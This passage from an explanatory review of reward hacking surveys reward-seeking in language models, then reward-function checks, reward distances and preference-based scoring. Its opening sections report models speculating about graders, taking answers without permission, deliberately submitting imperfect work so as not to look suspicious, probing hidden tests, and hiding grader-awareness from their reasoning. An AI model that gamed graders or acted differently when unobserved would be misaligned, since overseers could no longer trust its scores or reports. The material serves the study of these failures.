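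More recent models show similar behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, collects examples from the reports that companies publish with their models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) would check, and adjusted their answers to suit. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its trial submissions to find out about the hidden tests, and its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that setup.

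A model's written reasoning doesn't always show when the model is taking a grader into account. In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled for Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was considering a grader that neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, the internal activity differed between environments that were easy to hack and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the network's representation of the grader, the model earned less reward.

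### Do models learn to seek the grader's approval?

The boat in *CoastRunners* learned movements that happened to earn reward, without any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents the process that grades it and does what it expects that process to reward. Such a model could exploit flaws it had never encountered in training, because it would be looking for them.

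As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one. To tell them apart, the researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader, so they trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a claim about the grader as an established fact. Describing the grader in the prompt wouldn't work, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

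In an early version, the documents described only what the grader liked. This turned out to be ambiguous. A model that read that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumed users would like it too. So the final method puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *p* is how often a copy uses style A, the measure of reward-seeking is

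log-odds of *p* in the first copy − log-odds of *p* in the second

where the log-odds of *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make the results comparable between behaviours, because a habit that a model already shows 95% of the time has little room to rise. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right one each time.

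They then tested o3 at different stages of a training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model promises its supervisor to be honest and then finds that it can finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
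|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward, and its written reasoning often made that explicit. Across 14 coding evaluations involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. When the conflict in the documents was between other authorities, such as users and the law, the gap changed comparatively little.

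Learning to hack rewards had a similar effect on another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The version that had learned to do this shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

The rise in o3 varied across evaluations, and the versions tested may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the early version break its promise less often than it had before reading them, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a course project by vigji, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. A single course project is weak evidence, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in important ways, but the result is a reason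 not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

### Why varied training may not help

Designers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by making its training more varied. In one experiment, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. If the designer moves the coin around during training, running right stops earning reward. But seeking reward itself would still earn reward no matter how the designer rearranged the levels.

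Training in more varied environments may even encourage the habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a model makes a million attempts during training. With 10 environments, it gets 100,000 attempts to learn the particular tricks of each one, but with 10,000 it gets only 100. If what it learns in one environment carries over to the rest, though, it can practice working out what the grader rewards across all million attempts in both cases.

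*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, models this idea mathematically. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own chance of success, which improves with practice. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill, it becomes the dominant approach once there are enough environments. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

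The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. Other habits, such as checking one's work, also carry over between environments, so training in varied environments should favour reward-seeking only where it brings an extra advantage.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Tests on several training setups and models support the framework's account of how traits spread, but whether reward-seeking spreads in a particular company's training depends on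 how much advantage it brings there, which somebody would have to measure.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a designer can't remove every flaw from a reward, limiting how far the agent goes in pursuing it can still help. One way is to start from a policy that people already trust and penalise the agent for moving away from it. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan worked out how much protection this gives. If *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy encounters, then

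true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations of the reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the trusted policy's. If *r* is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is instead 9 and the proxy rises by 1.5, the lower bound is −0.375, so the new policy may be worse than the trusted one even though the proxy rose more than in the first case.

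Most developers of language models penalise changes in the model's actions, which are its choices of words. The formula suggests also penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches. For example, a small change in how a car accelerates can leave it parked on a slip road. In four settings, including traffic control and language model training, penalising changes in situations prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. This method needs a trusted policy that is already reasonably good, and it also holds back improvements the designer would have welcomed.

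Distance from a trusted policy is less reliable as an alarm. A good new policy can differ from the trusted one as much as a bad one does. Pan and colleagues tested whether this distance could identify bad policies without access to the true reward, using at most 23 policies per task. They scored detectors by how often a bad policy got a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The average distance between the trusted policy's actions and the tested policy's actions scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but 45% in the epidemic. A detector based on how much that distance varied scored 88% in the epidemic but 57% on one of the traffic tasks. Every detector did badly on at least one task.

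### Stopping early

In the longer *Riverraid* run, true reward rose before it fell, so stopping midway through training would have produced a better agent. The same pattern appears when reward models are over-optimised, and there the common penalty on distance helped no more than stopping early would have.

Deciding when to stop training requires measuring something other than the proxy reward, which kept rising in *Riverraid*, just as the weak judge's marks did for the medical model in the previous section. In traffic control or an epidemic, the true reward may be available only occasionally or not at all. Stopping early also helps little when a larger network goes straight to a bad strategy, and it leaves the flaw in the reward for the next training run.

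### Repairing the environment

Designers can also fix the flaw. DeepMind's researchers suggest also requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. For language models, developers can put scoring code out of reach or penalise known forms of cheating. In Anthropic's 2025 study, preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

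The same study tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated, but much less of the misbehaviour spread to other tasks, probably because the model no longer learned to treat its cheating as disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy because later research found that it can still have unwanted effects.

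Repairs work best when the agent has stumbled on a trick, as the boat did. A reward-seeking model may learn from a repair only that that trick no longer earns reward. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from an earlier study, in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If a developer penalises every case of cheating that the grader catches, an honest model and one that cheats only where the grader can't detect it will earn the same reward.

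## How can a reward function be checked?

People discovered most of the flaws in the previous section only after training an agent. Designers can find some flaws before training by calculating a few returns by hand or by comparing the reward's rankings with people's, but others appear only in a trained agent's behavior.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

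| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints about how to act, with no guarantee that they leave the goal unchanged |
| 2. Order of preference | It ranks two trajectories the opposite way from nearly everyone |
| 3. Risk tolerance | It accepts more risk than people would |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained agents keep doing something bad that earns reward |
| 5. Missing attributes | No term covers an outcome that people care about |
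| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until one agent did well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The designer hasn't written down the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends a trajectory |

To check for loopholes, the designer takes a trajectory that contains a bad behaviour, changes only that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the trajectory with the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. A reward function can also count the same outcome twice. For example, one with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

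The seventh check has two exceptions. A designer has good reason to change the reward after watching an agent if what they saw changed their mind about the goal, or if they are only adjusting hints that are separate from the goal. Otherwise the reward may suit one learning algorithm and fail with others, as Booth and colleagues found.

### Nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen clearly mixed hints into the reward, and two more arguably did. The researchers examined ten of the papers more closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. Eight of those ten contained hints, and none separated the hints from the goal or used a safe form, such as the potential-based hints that cancel out. One team did report that its racing car missed the best line through the track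 because the reward kept the car near the middle.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car.

One reward from 2019 gives a car up to 5 points for each tenth of a second of driving. It deducts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second that passes, 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. A car that drives for 12.5 seconds and then crashes earns

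125 × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 = 601.5

A car that stays parked for the full 50 seconds earns −50. The collision penalty is so small that a fifth of a second of driving makes up for it. Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for both the crash and staying parked in nine papers, and in seven of them the crash earned more. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

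### How much risk does a reward accept?

The third check is for rewards that rank the parked car correctly, as the other two did. It asks how likely a crash has to be before the car does better by staying parked. Suppose a drive succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Its average return is

*p* × G(success) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each outcome. At the indifference point, this equals the return for staying parked. Solving for *p* gives

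*p* = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At that point, the car completes *p* / (1 − *p*) drives for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a route. The distance per crash is therefore

(*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of the route

A 2018 reward function for crossing road junctions deducts 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

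| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

So *p* is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, which is about five safe crossings for each crash, or one crash every 110 metres. Under this reward, a car that crashes that often scores the same as one that stays parked.

Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a crash about every kilometre is acceptable. A drunk driver aged 16 or 17 goes about 2,000 times as far between crashes, by a rough estimate from American accident statistics. According to the formula, the junction reward's collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require 2,000 kilometres between crashes.

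Early in training, an agent might respond to such a penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value as the agent improves.

A car trained on a reward that fails these checks may still drive safely, because all nine rewards score a safe drive above a crash. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in a snowstorm, and should stay parked. Passing the checks is weak evidence that a reward is sound, because each check covers only the trajectories that somebody thought to compare.

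These results describe rewards from 2020 and earlier. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) examined driving rewards, including several from the same papers. Most of the papers added their reward terms together, nine left out comfort, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The researchers did not repeat the crash calculations, so their review doesn't show whether newer rewards allow less risk. The only validation method they found was the list of eight checks, which they consider hard to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving.

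### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can look very different and still rank every policy in the same order. For example, doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping rewards leaves the ranking unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called EPIC that removes such differences before comparing two reward functions, without training an agent on either.

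EPIC first corrects the reward R for each transition, which consists of a situation *s*, an action *a* and the next situation *s′*:

corrected reward = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + average of [γR(*s′*, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random situations. A potential-based hint subtracts the potential of *s* from both R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) and R(*s*, A, S′). Since the formula subtracts the second from the first, the potential cancels. The potential of *s′* cancels in a similar way. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over many transitions:

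distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Comparing reward functions directly can reveal differences that don't show up in a trained agent's behavior. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for crossing a small grid that lead to the same route as long as the agent never slips. One has a large penalty for falling off a cliff, so its best route on slippery ground stays further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

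They also tested whether the distance predicts how well agents do. They trained agents on several rewards in a maze, then moved a wall and trained new agents on the same rewards. The table shows returns under the correct reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the correct reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
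| Correct reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from examples of the correct reward | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, first version | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, second version | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, a small distance went with a good result except in the last row, Mirage, which Gleave and colleagues designed to fool the measure. Mirage matches the correct reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more than the real goal does. Its distance was small at first because the transitions came from an agent that moved at random and rarely reached that spot. When they added transitions from an expert agent, which often got around the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. This kind of check can't find a flaw in situations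 that it never samples.

EPIC deliberately ignores how the environment works. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use that information to get a stronger guarantee. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Suppose that switching policies looks like an improvement, or at least no loss, under the second reward. The loss under the first is then limited:

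loss ≤ U × distance × (best possible return − worst possible return)

U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. A lower limit also holds, so a large distance means some such switch does real harm. In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

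The guarantee covers environments with a finite number of situations and assumes the distance is calculated exactly. A simulated robot arm has continuous positions, so the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.9 apart when the true distance was 0, and two opposite rewards came out 1.7 apart. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards correctly. EPIC has a similar limitation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating it exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

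The distance between two rewards shows whether one is right only if the other is known to be correct. On a benchmark, researchers can hide the correct reward from a learning method and measure how closely the method recovers it. A taxi company has no correct reward to compare with, and if it had one, it would use it to train the taxi. It could still compare several candidates, since two that are far apart can't both be right. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a group of similar rewards learned by different methods is more likely to be correct, but methods that learn from the same careless raters could all make the same mistake.

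### Comparing a reward with people's judgements

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) replaces the correct reward with human comparisons. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and says which is better, and software checks whether the reward gives the same answer:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

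P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a passenger likes the middle taxi drive best, then the slow one, then the fast one, and likes the fourth drive from the first section least. That fourth drive takes 28 minutes and has four hard brakes. The designer's reward deducts 1 point per minute and *w* = 2 points per hard brake.

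| Pair | Passenger prefers | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, fast | Middle | 32 and 32 | Tie |
| Middle, slow | Middle | 32 and 30 | Disagree |
| Slow, fast | Slow | 30 and 32 | Agree |
| Middle, fourth | Middle | 32 and 36 | Agree |
| Slow, fourth | Slow | 30 and 36 | Agree |

TAC = (3 − 1) / √(5 × 4) ≈ 0.45

Raising *w* to 2.1 breaks the tie in the middle drive's favour and lifts the score to 0.6. No value of *w* does better, because none ranks the middle drive above both the fast and the slow one. If the designer instead deducts 0.3 times the square of the number of hard brakes, all five pairs agree and the score is 1. So when no weight can raise the score, the weighted sum itself may be wrong, which the questions in Shi and Knox's procedure can't reveal.

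The score depends on which trajectories the person sees and on whether their answers reflect what they want. It also counts every pair equally, so a reward that gets 99 minor comparisons right but ranks a crash above a parked car would score 0.98.

### Does the score help designers?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it.

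Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Each participant saw 15 pairs of video clips, together with an expert's preference for each pair and the returns under the participant's current weights. Six also saw the TAC score, which updated after every change to the weights. The researchers then trained agents on the final rewards and counted how often the craft landed on the pad.

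| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average success rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Success rates of individual rewards | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.60, 0.17, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in success was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.042), and with so few participants, one or two different results could have changed the conclusion. Even with the score, choosing weights took a lot of work. The number of adjustments ranged from 5 to 89.

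A high TAC didn't guarantee a good agent, since TAC measures whether a reward ranks trajectories correctly, not whether an agent can learn from it. Agents trained on one reward with a TAC of 0.68 never landed on the pad, while agents trained on another with a TAC of 0.62 always did. One participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. That reward had a TAC of 0.73, but its agents landed on the pad only 17% of the time, perhaps because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from.

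### Using the score for training

Since adjusting weights by hand was so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also had software find them. TAC itself is no use for this, because it changes in jumps when a pair switches from disagreement to agreement. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of *y* × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and *y* is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises.

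The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a comparison that strongly contradicts the current reward has little influence on the weights. The standard method, based on the Bradley–Terry formula, keeps adjusting the weights to fit such a comparison. Soft-TAC is therefore less sensitive to wrong answers, but it will also tend to give little weight to contradictory answers from a minority of passengers who want something different.

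On Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC's rewards had an average success rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the standard method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers used 1,429 comparisons based on lap times to learn the weight on progress along the track and kept the other weights fixed.

| Method | Weight on progress | Average best lap | Cars that didn't finish a lap, out of 552 |
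|---|---|---|---|
| Game's default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 seconds | 5.0 |
| Standard method | 0.5 | 277.7 seconds | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 seconds | 1.2 |

The researchers also used 118 comparisons of driving styles to learn the weights on overtaking and collisions. For an aggressive style, Soft-TAC gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and almost removed the collision penalty. For a timid style, it gave overtaking no weight and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The two agents drove very differently, and the timid one had fewer collisions. But the aggressive agent didn't finish significantly higher than one trained on the default reward, because collisions and leaving the track slowed it down. In both experiments, people had already chosen the terms and fixed most of the weights, so the results don't show that comparisons alone could produce a complete racing reward.

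### Checking the trained agent

After training, designers can judge the agent by a measure that isn't in the reward, such as landings on the pad or collisions per race. They also need to look at the return to tell a faulty reward from an agent that hasn't learned.

A separate measure misses any outcome it doesn't record, and it becomes less independent once designers use it to choose between agents. In the Gran Turismo experiments, the researchers used measures of the intended driving style to pick which policies to evaluate, then reported some of the same measures as results. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but the individual figures may overstate how well each method performed.

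Designers can also try the reward in a new environment. Suppose people want a taxi to use the motorway if possible, then the main road, and a street past a school only as a last resort. A reward that ranks the school street second produces the same behaviour until the motorway closes. Closing it in a simulator would expose the mistake. To test the reward and not just the old policy, the designer should also train a new agent in the changed environment, as Gleave and colleagues did when they moved the wall.

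Abouelazm and colleagues suggest checking reward functions by adapting software that already generates dangerous traffic situations for testing. The software could try far more situations than a person could, but it would still miss a flaw like the one in Mirage if that flaw showed up only in situations it never generated.

Finally, people can watch what the agent does. That is how the BIRD raters found the flailing robots with high scores. But a video can't show everything, and viewers can easily miss rare events. If a taxi does something dangerous on one trip in 1,000, somebody who watches 100 trips has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A capable language model may also recognise the test and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it.
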